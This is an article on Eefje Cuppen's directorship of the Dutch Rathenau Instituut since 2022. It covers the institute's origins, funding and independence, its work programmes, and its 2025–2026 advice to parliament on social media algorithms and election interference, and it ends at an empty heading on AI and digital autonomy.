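# Eefje Cuppen and the Rathenau Instituut: technology assessment for the Dutch parliament since 2022

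## The Rathenau Instituut and its task when Cuppen became director

The Rathenau Instituut is a public research institute in The Hague. It studies how science and technology affect society and reports its findings to the Dutch parliament, the government and the public. Eefje Cuppen, a professor at Leiden University, has directed it since 1 October 2022.

The Rathenau Instituut does technology assessment, which means studying a technology's likely effects on society early enough to inform decisions about it. Free phone apps, for example, are often funded by advertisers who want to know who sees their ads, so trackers follow users across apps and websites, and companies trade the resulting data. Engineers can explain how the tracking works, and technology assessment adds the study of how this trade affects privacy, security and democracy, and what a country could do instead. The institute's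 annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), mentions two alternatives: advertising based on the content of the page rather than on the reader, and paying for online services. Both have drawbacks; paid services, for instance, exclude people who cannot afford them. Much of the choice falls to legislators who have no particular reason to know how the online advertising market works.

Parliamentary technology assessment is done for a parliament by an office inside it or an institute outside it. The Rathenau Instituut is outside the Dutch parliament, which is only one of its audiences. In a self-evaluation, the Rathenau Instituut (2006) described its task as strengthening public debate and political judgement on the social and ethical questions that science and technology raise.

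### Origins and legal task

At the end of the 1970s, when hardly anyone in the Netherlands had a computer, the Minister for Science Policy appointed a committee to map the opportunities and threats of what people then called microelectronics. Its chairman was Gerhart Rathenau (1911–1989), a professor of experimental physics who had earlier run the physics laboratory of the electronics company Philips in Eindhoven. According to the Rathenau Instituut's (2021) retrospective on its first 35 years, the committee's main advice was to prepare society for microelectronics, involve citizens in thinking about the consequences, and study the social significance of technology systematically.

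The Dutch economics journal ESB (1980) found the committee's report clear about the direction of the technology, vague about the economic effects and nearly silent on the social and cultural ones. The committee admitted that anything it wrote about social and cultural influence could only be speculation, and therefore asked for research that was as broad as possible. The journal's verdict was harsh but fair. It is also a decent argument for a permanent institute, since a single committee reporting once, before the chips had arrived, could hardly have known more.

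Heated arguments over nuclear energy and artificial reproduction added to the urgency. In 1986 the Minister of Education and Science founded the Nederlandse Organisatie voor Technologisch Aspectenonderzoek (NOTA), the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment. NOTA wanted decisions about science and technology to include more considerations and more groups of people. In 1994 it was renamed after Rathenau, and the term "technology assessment" was added to its founding decree.

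The institute took longer to settle on a way of working. In its early years it mostly carried out or commissioned research. After an evaluation in 1999 it moved towards organising debate, experimenting with festivals, theatre, film and mock trials, and outsourced much of the underlying research. By 2006 it had concluded that this outsourcing was a mistake, or at least not ideal. Staff needed to do their own research to be credible as experts in the media, and the institute needed in-house knowledge to respond quickly when a subject suddenly became urgent.

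By then the institute also had the task of providing facts about the science system, which consists of the organisations, money, people and rules through which a country's research is done. The government wanted a firmer factual basis for its policy on that system. The institute dates this addition to 2004, but the explanatory note to the *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009), the revised founding decree from the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (Ministry of Education, Culture and Science), gives 2005. The revised decree made this work a regular part of the institute's legal task.

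Education ministers restate that task when they send the institute's work programme, its published plan of themes and projects, to the House of Representatives (the Tweede Kamer, the directly elected chamber of parliament). In *Werkprogramma Rathenau Instituut 2025-2026*, the then minister Eppo Bruins (2024) wrote that the institute's job is to contribute to public debate and political judgement on issues connected with or resulting from scientific and technological developments. It also has to improve understanding of how the science system works.

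The decree is more specific, listing ethical, social, cultural and legal aspects and singling out the two chambers of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament as bodies whose judgement the institute should support. The institute must also inform the cabinet and parliament about the science system, whether or not they have asked. This provision matters because it lets the institute bring up something unwelcome without an invitation.

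### Money and independence

The institute is not a separate legal entity. It belongs administratively to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), which employs the staff, manages the organisation and passes on the ministry's money. The institute's own board adopts the work programme and the budget. In 2022, the year Cuppen arrived, about sixty people worked there, the equivalent of fifty full-time jobs. Two thirds of the staff were mainly researchers.

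Its income has grown since then:

| Income (€ million) | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic funding from the ministry | 4.97 | 6.02 |
| External funding | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Other | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | 5.61 | 7.14 |

The ministry's basic grant made up about 84 per cent of the institute's income in 2025. External funding reduces its dependence on government only slightly, because ministries are among the external funders, along with the European Union and Dutch research funders.

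Because the Rathenau Instituut depends on government money, it might not judge the government freely. The institute acknowledges this dependence on its page *Who we are*, where it compares itself with the universities, which also get most of their money from the state and work independently of it. This comparison does not guarantee the institute's independence, so the arrangements in the decree deserve a closer look.

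The most important safeguard of the institute's independence is probably the board's control of the work programme. The board has to consult the minister before adopting a programme, and the minister then sends it to parliament with an opinion. The board must later account for what it did with that opinion, but the decree gives the minister no veto. The minister's power over appointments is also limited. The minister appoints board members for four years, renewable once, but the sitting board nominates them, and the Academy and the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an advisory body to the government, also have a say. Before 2009 the Academy and the Council made the nominations themselves. The change brought more independence, but it also means that the board proposes its own successors.

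Before the institute accepts an externally funded project, it checks the project against its legal tasks and against conditions such as the freedom to publish the results. It also aims to keep external funding to at most 20 per cent on top of the basic grant. The figure rose from 14 per cent in 2024 to 18 per cent in 2025.

The Academy serves as a buffer between the institute and the ministry, and the decree requires it to guarantee the institute's independence in the content of its work. Yet the Academy also runs its own research institutes, so it is part of the science system that the Rathenau Instituut has to study. An evaluation committee noted this in 2006 and asked for clear written agreements. Under the resulting rules, either side can take a dispute about independence to the minister, who may appoint a mediator to give binding advice. The decree has no such procedure for a dispute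 with the minister. The Academy must also agree to the institute's budget and can refuse if it gives reasons, so the institute has slightly less financial freedom than EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* suggests when it describes the institute's financial autonomy as guaranteed.

The institute's record is a better test of its independence than the rules are. In May 2025 it published figures showing that government spending on research and development would fall from €9.7 billion in 2024 to €8.4 billion in 2029, which did not help the ministry responsible for science. It also studied the future of human interaction at the request of the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence and security service, and then advised legislators to limit the use of new data sources and clarify the oversight of such services.

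A case from November 2026 is more delicate because the minister who asked the question had a poor score to explain. The Netherlands scores 0.76 on the Academic Freedom Index, below most countries in the European Union, and education minister Rianne Letschert asked the institute whether such international rankings give an accurate picture. She might well have hoped to hear that they do not. In *Meten is weten*, Belleman and Bergshoeff (2026) report that the institute found the rankings varied and sometimes contradictory, because they use different definitions and compare different things. The institute also called for a monitor designed for the Netherlands. Its answer makes the low score somewhat less damaging, but it would also commit the country to regular measurement, so it does not seem intended to make the problem go away.

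People who deal with the institute seem satisfied with its independence. The Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut's *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023), the report of an external committee, cites a survey in which neither close partners nor more distant readers disputed that independence. The consultancy Berenschot did the survey for the institute and later supported the committee, so the survey's findings and the committee's are less separate than they look. The institute has not been visibly punished for awkward reports, as its basic grant rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check which subjects were left out of its work programmes. The committee remarked that even people involved with the institute could not always tell how it picked its priorities.

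### Routes into parliament

No rule obliges members of parliament to read the Rathenau Instituut's work. Because the institute is outside parliament, it has to bring its work to them, and it employs parliamentary liaisons to maintain contact. In the early 2000s it went further and regularly seconded staff to the House's own research office.

The most formal route is a request from the House. A committee proposes a study, and the Presidium (the House's governing board) submits the proposal to the full House, which decides. The process can be quick. The committee for Digital Affairs proposed a study of algorithms and election interference on 10 September 2025, and the Presidium put it to the House two weeks later.

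Far more often the institute acts on its own initiative, with a message to parliament (*Bericht aan het parlement*), a short advisory paper that usually arrives before a debate. In 2020 it sent 21 of them, against 25 full reports. A recent one, *Herziening van de Wiv 2017*, dates from 20 August 2026, two weeks before a committee debate on the intelligence services. In it, the institute pointed out that the revision of the law governing those services had been off the agenda for some time, and repeated its advice to set limits on new data sources. A member of parliament can read such a message in ten minutes, and it draws on research the institute has already done.

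Members also question the institute's researchers in person at round-table discussions, for which the institute submits a position paper beforehand. In 2025, Mariëtte van Huijstee answered questions at a House discussion on how much central government depends on foreign technology companies.

Other parliaments have similar bodies, and most of the European ones belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA). In 2021, when the Rathenau Instituut chaired it, EPTA had 23 member organisations, some of them from outside Europe. Members write joint reports and compare their work, which is useful partly because the same technology raises different concerns in different places. Cuppen's predecessor, Melanie Peters, gave the example of cameras in public spaces, saying that the Dutch mainly worry about their privacy, while Mexicans, with about a hundred murders a day, mainly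 hope for more safety.

### Cuppen's appointment

Peters died in the summer of 2021, and Henk de Jong ran the institute as interim director for about a year. At the request of the board and staff, he spread responsibility for management over a larger group, including the coordinators of the research teams. An advisory committee that included staff members unanimously nominated Cuppen as Peters's permanent successor, and the boards of the institute and the Academy jointly decided to appoint her, as the decree requires.

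Cuppen studied Technology and Society at Eindhoven University of Technology, received her doctorate from the Institute for Environmental Studies of VU Amsterdam and worked at Delft University of Technology. In 2020 she became Professor of Governance of Sustainability at Leiden. She researches citizen participation and conflict in the energy transition, the move away from fossil fuels. Disputes over energy projects usually involve more than engineering. Residents, companies and officials may disagree about who carries the burden, whose knowledge counts and who decides, and a plan that ignores those questions tends to face opposition later.

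She kept the Leiden chair for one day a week, so she still works within the science system that her institute studies. Three of the institute's researchers were also professors at the time of the evaluation. Her Rathenau Instituut staff profile, *Prof. dr. ir. Eefje Cuppen*, also lists a seat on the supervisory board of a Dutch platform for citizen participation and government policy.

Maria Henneman, who chairs the institute's board, cited that research as a main reason for choosing Cuppen. In the institute's announcement, she said Cuppen studies how the participation of citizens and stakeholders can bring a wide range of values, knowledge and interests into view, "so that solutions have a firmer basis". NOTA had a similar aim in 1986. Henneman also praised Cuppen as a communicator, a useful quality in a director who has to get the attention of the 150 members of the House for her reports.

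Cuppen's reasons for becoming director were partly personal. She said she had followed the institute since her student days and admired both its research and its role in getting the social questions around technology onto the agenda. She expected that role to grow, now that technology was "affecting our daily lives ever more deeply".

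## Cuppen's account of the mission and the work programmes from 2022

Cuppen's first work programme as director was the Rathenau Instituut's *Science, Technology and Innovation for Society* (2023), which set out plans for 2023 and 2024. Much of the preparation probably took place before she started, since the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2023) sent the programme to the House on 13 February 2023, four and a half months into her tenure.

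### The 2023–2024 programme

The programme had four themes: digitalisation, climate, health, and knowledge for transitions. A transition here means a fundamental change in how a society does something, such as producing energy or caring for the sick. The institute also had its legal task of explaining the science system, which later documents list as a fifth theme.

The institute chose digitalisation because digital technology can help or hinder nearly every other change, from relieving staff shortages to protecting against new security threats. It chose climate because food, energy and industry all have to change to stay within the planet's limits, and health because an ageing population needs more care while vacancies go unfilled. The fourth theme concerned how to get scientists, companies, officials and citizens to produce knowledge that helps with the other three.

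These themes mostly start from a problem in society. The Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut observed that the institute used to take a new technology and ask what it would mean for society, but now more often takes a social problem and asks what science and technology can do about it. This approach suits politicians, who have problems to solve, but it partly assumes that technology will be part of the answer. The institute guarded against this assumption by writing that some problems mainly call for social innovation, with technology playing a modest role, and by planning to study how to phase out polluting technology and share the costs fairly.

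Under digitalisation, the institute planned to look at human rights in a time of geopolitical tension, the government's own use of algorithms, everyday digital life, and the dominance of technology companies. It said that four to five million people in the Netherlands, a country of about 18 million, cannot participate effectively in the digital society.

In the digitalisation chapter, the institute promised to explore what a "metaverse", a shared virtual world, might look like. The chapter did not mention generative AI, which produces text and images. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just as the institute was finishing its plans, so the omission was mostly bad luck. It still shows why a two-year plan needs some slack. The institute aims to spend about 80 per cent of its plannable capacity on the work programme and keeps the rest for outside requests, tenders and current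 events.

The Rathenau Instituut's next work programme, *Science, Technology, and Innovation in Society*, listed generative AI, quantum technology and immersive technology (such as virtual reality) as emerging technologies whose effects on privacy, autonomy and health the institute had shown in the previous two years.

### The evaluation and the changes after it

The institute's founding decree requires an outside evaluation every five years. The institute has given both 2023 and 2024 as the year of the latest evaluation, but 2023 is correct. It was due in 2022, but the board postponed it by a year after Melanie Peters died. The decree setting up the evaluation committee, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingsbesluit Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut 2017–2022* (2023), appeared on 12 June 2023. The committee visited the institute on 30 June and finished its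 report on 16 October. The board replied on 1 November and the minister on 30 November.

The evaluation covered 2017 to 2022. Cuppen was director for only the last three months of that period, so it mostly describes the institute she inherited rather than how she has run it.

The committee, chaired by Simone Buitendijk, then head of the University of Leeds, was very positive about the institute's influence, quality, organisational health and efficiency. The institute had published more than a hundred reports in the period, which the committee thought impressive for an institute of its size. The institute's 2017 report on public values in the digital society was an important basis for the government's 2018 digitalisation strategy.

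Some of the committee's evidence was limited, as it relied heavily on the institute's self-evaluation and some fifty attached documents, along with a one-day visit and a few outside interviews. The institute had also arranged a small peer review, in which six experts read six of its reports. They mostly gave scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well the researchers had carried out the work. The few scores of 2 were mainly for clarity, because some reports did not say whom they were for, with one each for method and for grounding in the scientific literature. The institute took this as a warning that keeping reports short should not stop it from explaining how it had reached its conclusions.

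The criticisms were mild but related. People tended to know the institute for one or two subjects rather than the full range of its work. Some scientists wanted it to be more scientific, and some politicians found its recommendations too vague to turn into policy. The institute had become less prominent in public debate and was reluctant to take positions because it feared compromising its independence. The committee thought this fear was exaggerated and argued that an independent institute may take a position if the position is well founded and serves no other interest.

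It made seven recommendations:

1. Assess influence by what changed as a result of the work, as well as by counting publications and mentions.
2. Work out what "public values" means and use the idea more systematically.
3. Be more visible in public debate, as an interpreter of other people's positions.
4. Shift the emphasis from original research to synthesis of existing studies.
5. Pay more attention to open science (making research freely accessible) and citizen science (involving the public in it).
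6. Clarify who decides what inside the institute.
7. Simplify the evaluation, and bring the work programme into the same five-year cycle.

In the Rathenau Instituut's *Bestuurlijke reactie evaluatierapport* (2023), the board accepted nearly all of this. It promised an institute-wide programme on public values and said it would put the director and staff forward as media experts more often. It objected only on synthesis, writing that the institute's projects almost always began with existing knowledge but that the institute also needed to do its own research, partly to judge other people's. This was a reasonable argument, given that the institute had earlier regretted outsourcing its research. Robbert Dijkgraaf, the minister at the time, did not settle the matter. In his response, he called the balance between synthesis and original research a recurring subject of conversation with the institute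 (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2023).

Dijkgraaf had no objection to a longer work programme, though he wanted to stay informed about short-term plans. The institute and the ministry then agreed to set the main lines of the programme for six years and check every two years whether they need adjusting. This gives projects more time, but the committee had asked for a programme that matched the five-year evaluation cycle. If the six years count from 2023, when the institute set the themes, they end in 2028, and the 2027–2028 programme should adjust the existing plans without replacing them.

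The Rathenau Instituut also replaced its programme council with six advisory groups. The council had some twenty members, including a member of the European Parliament and a Shell employee, and advised on the whole programme, but the committee found that many members were too distant from the work. Each advisory group is attached to one programme, is chaired by a board member and includes "critical friends" from outside the institute. The group on the science system already existed, and almost all the new ones first met at the end of 2025, two years after the evaluation. The board and management also agreed that every two years, outside scientists and users of the institute's work would review the quality of a selection of it. The first review was due in early 2026.

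### "Valuable Voices"

Cuppen gave her fullest account of how she sees the institute's mission in a lecture on 14 November 2024, a year after the board promised to make its director more visible. In *Valuable Voices*, Cuppen (2024) asked what it would take for science, technology and innovation to help with society's problems in a way that lets different groups be heard. She thinks this does not happen by itself, and gave that as her reason for joining the institute.

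She began with how science and technology can affect a social problem. They can open up new possibilities, as affordable solar panels did for local ownership of energy. They can also give people something concrete to argue about. The protests against the Covid pass, a digital proof of vaccination or testing, brought out disagreements over values that might otherwise have stayed vague. But science and technology can also strengthen existing interests. Her example was hydrogen, where a study she co-wrote found that established companies dominate development and citizens have little room to take part. And people can use science to delay action, as the tobacco industry's defenders did when they kept calling for more research long after scientists agreed that smoking was harmful.

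Cuppen argued that a rather small group currently decides what technology should be for. Scientists, experts and policymakers set most of the expectations about a new technology, and those expectations attract money and people, which makes some futures more likely than others. By the time everyone else gets to comment, much has already happened. Choices may also be built into the product. A smartphone may fit men's hands better than women's, and a district heating network may only be profitable if every household joins, leaving residents no choice.

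The missing voices in her account are therefore mainly those of people who have to live with a technology they did not help develop: residents, patients, citizens in general, and groups that algorithms disadvantage. She also said that society has no single voice and that the institute should bring out the differences.

This led to her most distinctive claim, that conflict is useful. She argued that conflict is a form of political engagement and so a normal part of democracy. It also reveals what is at stake for whom, which can help developers and policymakers find better solutions. Dealing with conflict early can also increase support for a decision and even speed it up, since ignored conflicts tend to return.

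The second reason is convincing. A planner can learn things from a protest against a wind farm that are missing from a cost calculation. The third is plausible, but Cuppen offered no figures, and the academic work she cited for this part of her argument was her own article on energy projects. Such projects have neighbours, permits and public hearings, so people can object before anything is built. A new chatbot or recommendation algorithm reaches millions of phones without any of these. Conflict may then come too late to influence the design, which makes organised dialogue more important for digital technology but also harder to do well.

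The lecture left open the harder problem of how decision-makers can tell an honest disagreement over values from a dispute that someone keeps alive for profit. Cuppen wanted people to embrace conflict, yet she had just described how companies manufactured controversy to hold back action on smoking and the climate. Decision-makers could treat conflicts over values as legitimate and hold factual claims to the usual scientific standards, but many disputes mix the two. Cuppen also gave no rule for deciding once everyone has been heard. That is arguably parliament's job, and an institute that advises parliament may be right to leave it to them.

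The institute uses a model with four domains to find out who is being left out. The domains are science and technology, legislation, society, and politics and policy. Researchers study each domain, from local to global level, and how the domains affect each other, then look for gaps. They first applied the model in 2017 to digitalisation and concluded that the Netherlands needed stronger supervisory bodies, a broader public debate and better legal protection of human rights. Cuppen said that study contributed in an important way to the creation of the House's permanent committee for Digital Affairs.

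She asked developers and policymakers to use conflict as information, and she asked more of her fellow scientists. Universities say that benefiting society is a core task, but only about a quarter of researchers were fully aware of the national programme meant to reward such work, and a third had never heard of it. She called it paradoxical that the cabinet had just announced cuts to science while often citing innovation as a solution to its problems. Still, she told universities that more money in the same system would not solve their problems, and she warned them against trying to go back to how things were. This must have been hard to say to colleagues facing budget cuts, and the cabinet could have quoted it in support of those cuts.

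Cuppen asked her own institute for restraint. She admitted that she sometimes finds it hard not to take sides, and that she learned only at the institute how much daily work independence takes, even in choosing words and accepting invitations. The evaluation committee had suggested relying on widely shared public values to combine independence with a stronger public role. Cuppen put more emphasis on the fact that people hold different values and rank them differently. Her approach is more realistic, since nearly everyone supports both privacy and security until they have to choose between them. It also makes the institute's task harder, because appealing to public values then resolves few disagreements.

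Cuppen did not mention AI by name in the lecture. She came closest when she spoke of discriminating algorithms and of schools, hospitals and public services that depend on a few large technology companies. She argued that this dependence carries major risks and that developing public digital infrastructure is one way to reduce it.

### The 2025–2026 programme

AI is much more prominent in the next work programme, which Cuppen and board chair Henneman introduced together. They began by discussing conflict, shifting power relations and Europe's search for competitiveness and strategic autonomy (the ability to act without depending on other powers). The programme kept the same five themes and the aim of clarifying how science, technology and innovation can help tackle urgent challenges "while bearing in mind public values".

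The institute also kept its three goals, which largely follow from its legal task. They are to show where science and technology affect public values and human rights, to encourage public debate and political judgement, and to support policy on how society absorbs new technology and organises research. The main change is that each theme now has one or two programmes with a narrower focus.

The institute has one programme on digitalisation, with two lines of work. The first concerns technology that imitates human contact. The institute asks, for instance, how virtual friends affect young people's mental health, and whether a "grief bot", a chatbot that imitates someone who has died, helps the bereaved. It planned a series of public dialogues on such questions, as well as research into human dignity and into how citizens, consumers and politicians can influence the technology.

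This line of work led to a proposal in January 2025, when two of the institute's researchers, Linda Kool and Bo Hijstek, argued in the newspaper *Trouw* that people should be able to record whether they want to live on as a grief bot, much as they can register as organ donors. Without such a record, they warned, a person could live on digitally against their will.

The second line is about the power of technology companies. The institute wants to know how these companies make their money, what national and European governments can demand of them, and what Dutch or European alternatives are possible. It focuses particularly on procurement, since a school or ministry that buys software also chooses which company to depend on. In 2025 the institute's board found that such dependence made the institute's own IT vulnerable too, and decided to discuss steps towards more digital sovereignty with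 the Academy, which handles much of that IT.

The health theme covers AI mainly for its effects on biotechnology research. AI can help researchers develop drugs for specific genetic profiles, and the institute expects it to change the field's pace and methods. The institute had concluded from its dialogues and research that public interests have only a weak place in medical innovation. Faster research would leave less time to correct that, so the institute wants to build public values into the governance of biotechnology now. In the science theme, it planned to study how AI affects research quality and the skills researchers need, and how dependent AI makes them on foreign companies.

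The plans are more focused than those of 2023 and deal with AI products that people already use, but the institute consulted less widely on them. For the previous programme it listed 38 people it had consulted, nearly all from ministries, advisory councils, universities, the media and other organisations. For these plans it held only a limited series of talks, because it was elaborating existing themes. That was a sensible use of time, but the institute wants to hear from poorly organised groups, and both rounds relied heavily on well-organised ones. The dialogues later in the process will have to make up for that.

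### Democracy and growth

In May 2025 Cuppen and Rinie van Est, a research coordinator at the institute, published an opinion piece in *Nederlands Dagblad* in response to new American policy on fossil fuels and AI. They called for a stronger democracy, so that the energy transition and digitalisation could proceed in a humane and environmentally friendly way. They wrote that governments should promote and regulate technology according to the public interest, and consider its harmful effects as well as its benefits.

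Van Est had made a related argument that same week with Irene Niet of Eindhoven University of Technology, in the *Oxford Energy Forum*. AI can make the electricity sector more efficient, but it also uses a lot of energy, and grid operators could become dependent on American or Chinese companies. Van Est and Niet wanted regulators to require AI systems in the sector to be transparent, open to public control and able to work with other systems. These demands are more practical than the call for a stronger democracy, and easier for a legislator to act on.

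Seven months later Peter Wennink, a former chief executive of the chip-machine maker ASML, presented very different priorities to the Ministry of Economic Affairs. His report, *De route naar toekomstige welvaart* ("The road to future prosperity"), starts from the claim that public services will come under pressure without economic growth. It argues that growth needs a breakthrough in labour productivity, which in turn needs large investments. Holland High Tech's *Wennink Report* (2025), a summary from an industry body that welcomed the recommendations, puts the investment needed for structural growth of at least 1.5 to 2 per cent at €151 to €187 billion.

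The news site IO+ described the report as a Dutch translation of Mario Draghi's report on Europe's competitiveness. Wennink wanted the money to go to a few domains in which the Netherlands could remain strategically relevant, because Europe was quickly losing ground to China and the United States. Critics found his report too technocratic, financially shaky and too harsh on social security, and thought he gave too little attention to people. In IO+'s *How Peter Wennink responds to the main criticism of his report* (2026), Wennink answers that anyone who wants to preserve healthcare, education and security has to make the economy grow.

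Wennink is right that someone has to pay for healthcare, and the Rathenau Instituut does not deny it. In its annual report for 2023, the institute (Rathenau Instituut, 2024) noted that the Netherlands was still short of the European goal of spending 3 per cent of national income on research and development, which is meant partly to stimulate growth. But Cuppen had said in her lecture that innovation policy should serve more than industry's needs and the country's earning capacity. She would want to know who chose Wennink's domains and what people living near the new factories think of them.

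Cuppen and Wennink differ most on timing. If Europe is falling behind as fast as Wennink believes, every year of consultation sets it back further, but if Cuppen is right about ignored conflicts, skipping consultation may cause longer delays later. Who is right probably depends on the project. A new factory or power line needs its neighbours' cooperation, while a research grant for chip design can go ahead without consulting many people.

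The government has since moved some way in Wennink's direction. In April 2026 *Sturen op innovatie* (2026), a message to parliament from the Rathenau Instituut, pointed out that the state was steering innovation more and more selectively, as the Jetten cabinet's coalition agreement confirmed. The institute did not object to steering itself, but told members of parliament that choosing directions for innovation is a political choice and that parliament should therefore weigh the values and interests involved. It listed at least four political questions, starting with the 3 per cent ambition.

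## Advice to parliament and work with European sister institutes, 2025–2026

The message on innovation policy was the institute's own idea. The House can also ask for a study, and in September 2025 it asked the institute for one on how social media algorithms could help someone interfere in Dutch elections.

### The study of algorithms and elections

In the Tweede Kamer's *Onderzoek Rathenau Instituut ‘Algoritmen en inmenging’* (2025), the committee for Digital Affairs asked the institute about recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and ranks the posts each user sees. It wanted to know what part they play in election interference, how people can use them to make a candidate or an issue more visible, what the law already does about this and what is still missing. One reason it gave for the request was that Romania's Constitutional Court had annulled a round of the 2024 presidential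 election, partly because of a campaign on TikTok. The institute was to deliver a short report before the municipal elections of March 2026.

The institute accepts a request from parliament if it fits the institute's legal task, work programme and capacity. This request fitted easily because the institute had recently started its own project on the same algorithms. It answered the House quickly and free of charge, and gained an audience there for its work. Because of this overlap, the case is weak evidence that parliament can steer the institute towards a subject it had not already chosen.

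The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief Verzoek aan het Rathenau Instituut inzake een onderzoek naar algoritmen* (2025) records that the House agreed to the request on 30 September. The general election followed on 29 October, and the institute sent its first findings in November. The Rathenau Instituut's message to parliament, *Verkiezingsdata onder democratische controle* (2025), states that without the platforms' internal data, outsiders could hardly establish whether anyone had coordinated interference. Platforms can see whether a network of automated accounts is pushing a political message and have the best chance of tracing who is behind it. Journalists and campaigners had found hateful AI-generated images in Facebook groups, extremist livestreams boosted by TikTok's algorithm, and automated accounts that might be steering the debate. These findings were fragmentary, and the institute said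 it did not have the full picture.

It therefore suggested that the House have the interior minister ask platforms to publish their post-election evaluations, or invite the platforms to share them directly. The European Commission already encouraged such evaluations in its guidelines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. Meta published evaluations after the 2024 European and French elections but not after the German and Polish ones, TikTok published one only after the Romanian presidential election, and the other large platforms published none.

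Mariëtte van Huijstee represented the institute at a House round table on 4 March 2026. The final report appeared on 11 March, a week before the municipal elections. The institute had met the deadline, but the report came far too late for anyone to act on it before the vote.

*Scrolling towards the ballot box* (Ex, Van Eeden and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to the way platforms earn money. The longer people stay, the more advertising a platform can sell. Since 2016 many large platforms have therefore ranked posts by expected engagement (likes, comments, shares and viewing time). Posts that play on emotion, mislead or incite people often do well by this measure. A foreign state can exploit this by running many accounts that spread the same message or hashtag and react to it. The fake reactions look like real interest, so the algorithm shows the message to more people, some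 of whom react too.

The researchers always use "amplification" to compare how widely a post spreads under one algorithm with how widely it would spread under another if users behaved the same. No recommendation algorithm is neutral, so anyone who objects to one has to say what should replace it.

The study covers seven platforms, including YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and X. The researchers read the literature, consulted experts and sent written questions to several platforms. They did not try to measure whether interference had changed any election result, and they left out chatbots. The study answered the committee's question, but that question was already becoming too narrow because more and more people seemed to be using chatbots for voting advice. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2026), the interior ministry, called this trend worrying because research had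 found that chatbots often give skewed advice.

Ex and colleagues recommend changing how platforms work, giving outsiders more information and making society more resilient. They list ten possible changes to the algorithms, such as "bridging", which would favour posts that build trust between groups over posts that get the most reactions. Platforms could also check posts before they go viral, or give new accounts less reach around elections, though limiting new accounts would also hurt honest newcomers. In an experiment on X, ranking anti-democratic and polarising posts lower improved how users saw people with other political views. The researchers admit they cannot tell whether the benefits of most of these changes outweigh the side effects, because nobody outside the companies can test them properly. Their recommendation to give outsiders more information is therefore the best supported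 part of their advice.

They also want the EU to look into "middleware", software that would let someone other than the platform choose what users see. An Instagram user could then have a newspaper or the local sports club arrange the feed.

The interior ministry can report posts that threaten the electoral process to the platforms, which then give those reports priority. It did so only twice during the 2025 election, once to X and once to Meta. Ex and colleagues suggest considering more room for the government to look for such posts on its own initiative. This is their riskiest suggestion, because ministers belong to parties that take part in elections. The researchers themselves warn that politicians can misuse the definition of interference. They ask for clear safeguards against censorship and political influence, and those safeguards would have to be strong.

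Cuppen contributed the foreword, in which she compares the algorithms to a megaphone and calls existing measures only partially effective. She also summarises the researchers' proposals but adds none of her own.

### What the government did with the advice

Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for Digital Economy and Sovereignty, and Pieter Heerma, the interior minister, replied on 1 June 2026. Their letter, published by the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026), also dealt with three reports by other organisations. By July the institute's main proposals stood as follows:

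| Advice | Action by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ask platforms for post-election evaluations | The regulator ACM asked for them on 10 December 2025. All the companies replied, though some were still working on theirs. |
| Set up an independent body to detect interference | The interior minister was preparing a law and an organisation. |
| Ask platforms which design changes they have considered or tested | The government endorsed this. |
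| Change the recommendation algorithms | The government referred this to research, partly to prepare for the review of the DSA in 2027. |
| Open platforms to middleware | The government was exploring this along with other alternatives. |

The institute can claim little credit for what looks like a good result. The regulator made its request only weeks after the institute's message, but the interior ministry said the request was based on the Commission's guidelines. The ministry had also told the House in July 2025, before the committee asked for the study, that it wanted a better view of foreign disinformation. In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Inzet weerbare democratische rechtsstaat en evaluatie verkiezingen* (2026), Heerma linked the new detection organisation to the coalition agreement and to examples in France, Sweden and Germany. The institute did not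 start these plans, though it may have strengthened the case for them.

Aerdts and Heerma wrote that the institute's advice on detection fitted their plans directly. This may overstate the agreement, because the institute wants an independent body, while the two ministers stressed that the government itself must be able to detect foreign campaigns. How independent the organisation will be depends on a bill that Heerma promised to put out for consultation at the end of 2026.

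The institute also disagreed with the government's promise in the coalition agreement to ban "addictive, polarising and anti-democratic algorithms". In *Niet verbieden, maar aanpassen* (2026) ("Don't ban, adapt"), it pointed out that this could mean banning certain content, designs or effects on users. A ban on polarising content would conflict with freedom of expression, which under European human rights law covers speech that offends, shocks or disturbs. A ban on effects would be hard to enforce because researchers can rarely prove them. Smitha Milli and colleagues did find in 2025 that Twitter's algorithm recommended tweets that made American users feel worse about their political opponents, but nobody knows whether the same holds for the Dutch. The institute therefore preferred rules on design, such as an obligation to offer users other algorithms.

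In their June letter, Aerdts and Heerma wrote of tackling such algorithms rather than banning them, which is closer to the institute's position. They did not say why they chose the softer word.

Two House committees debated the letter on 4 June. Aerdts said fines were the simple answer to platforms that broke the law, but NL Times (2026) reported that she shared members' doubts about whether the companies would make an effort. Barbara Kathmann, a member of the House, called for consequences beyond fines, and Aerdts replied that European governments would have to discuss them first.

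The Trimbos-instituut (2026), which studies mental health and addiction, also cited the report in a letter to members before that debate, to argue that digital influence affects people's autonomy and well-being too. Kathmann had thanked the institute a year earlier, after its researchers taught a breakfast class on AI in education for members of two committees. She wrote that it was time for AI's impact on society to get a better place in decision-making in The Hague. These responses show that people read and value the institute's work, which is necessary for influence but far from enough to change the law.

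The study of online tracking has produced even less visible change. The House requested it on 24 September 2024 (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming brief Verzoek aan het Rathenau Instituut over een onderzoek naar onlinetracking*, 2024). The institute concluded that recent legislation might not be enough to deal with the risks. Eddie van Marum, then state secretary for digitalisation, replied on 19 December 2025 that he took these concerns seriously. The Rathenau Instituut's board chose radioactive waste and embryo research as examples of the institute's influence for the annual report, and nothing from its work on digital technology.

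### AI and digital autonomy

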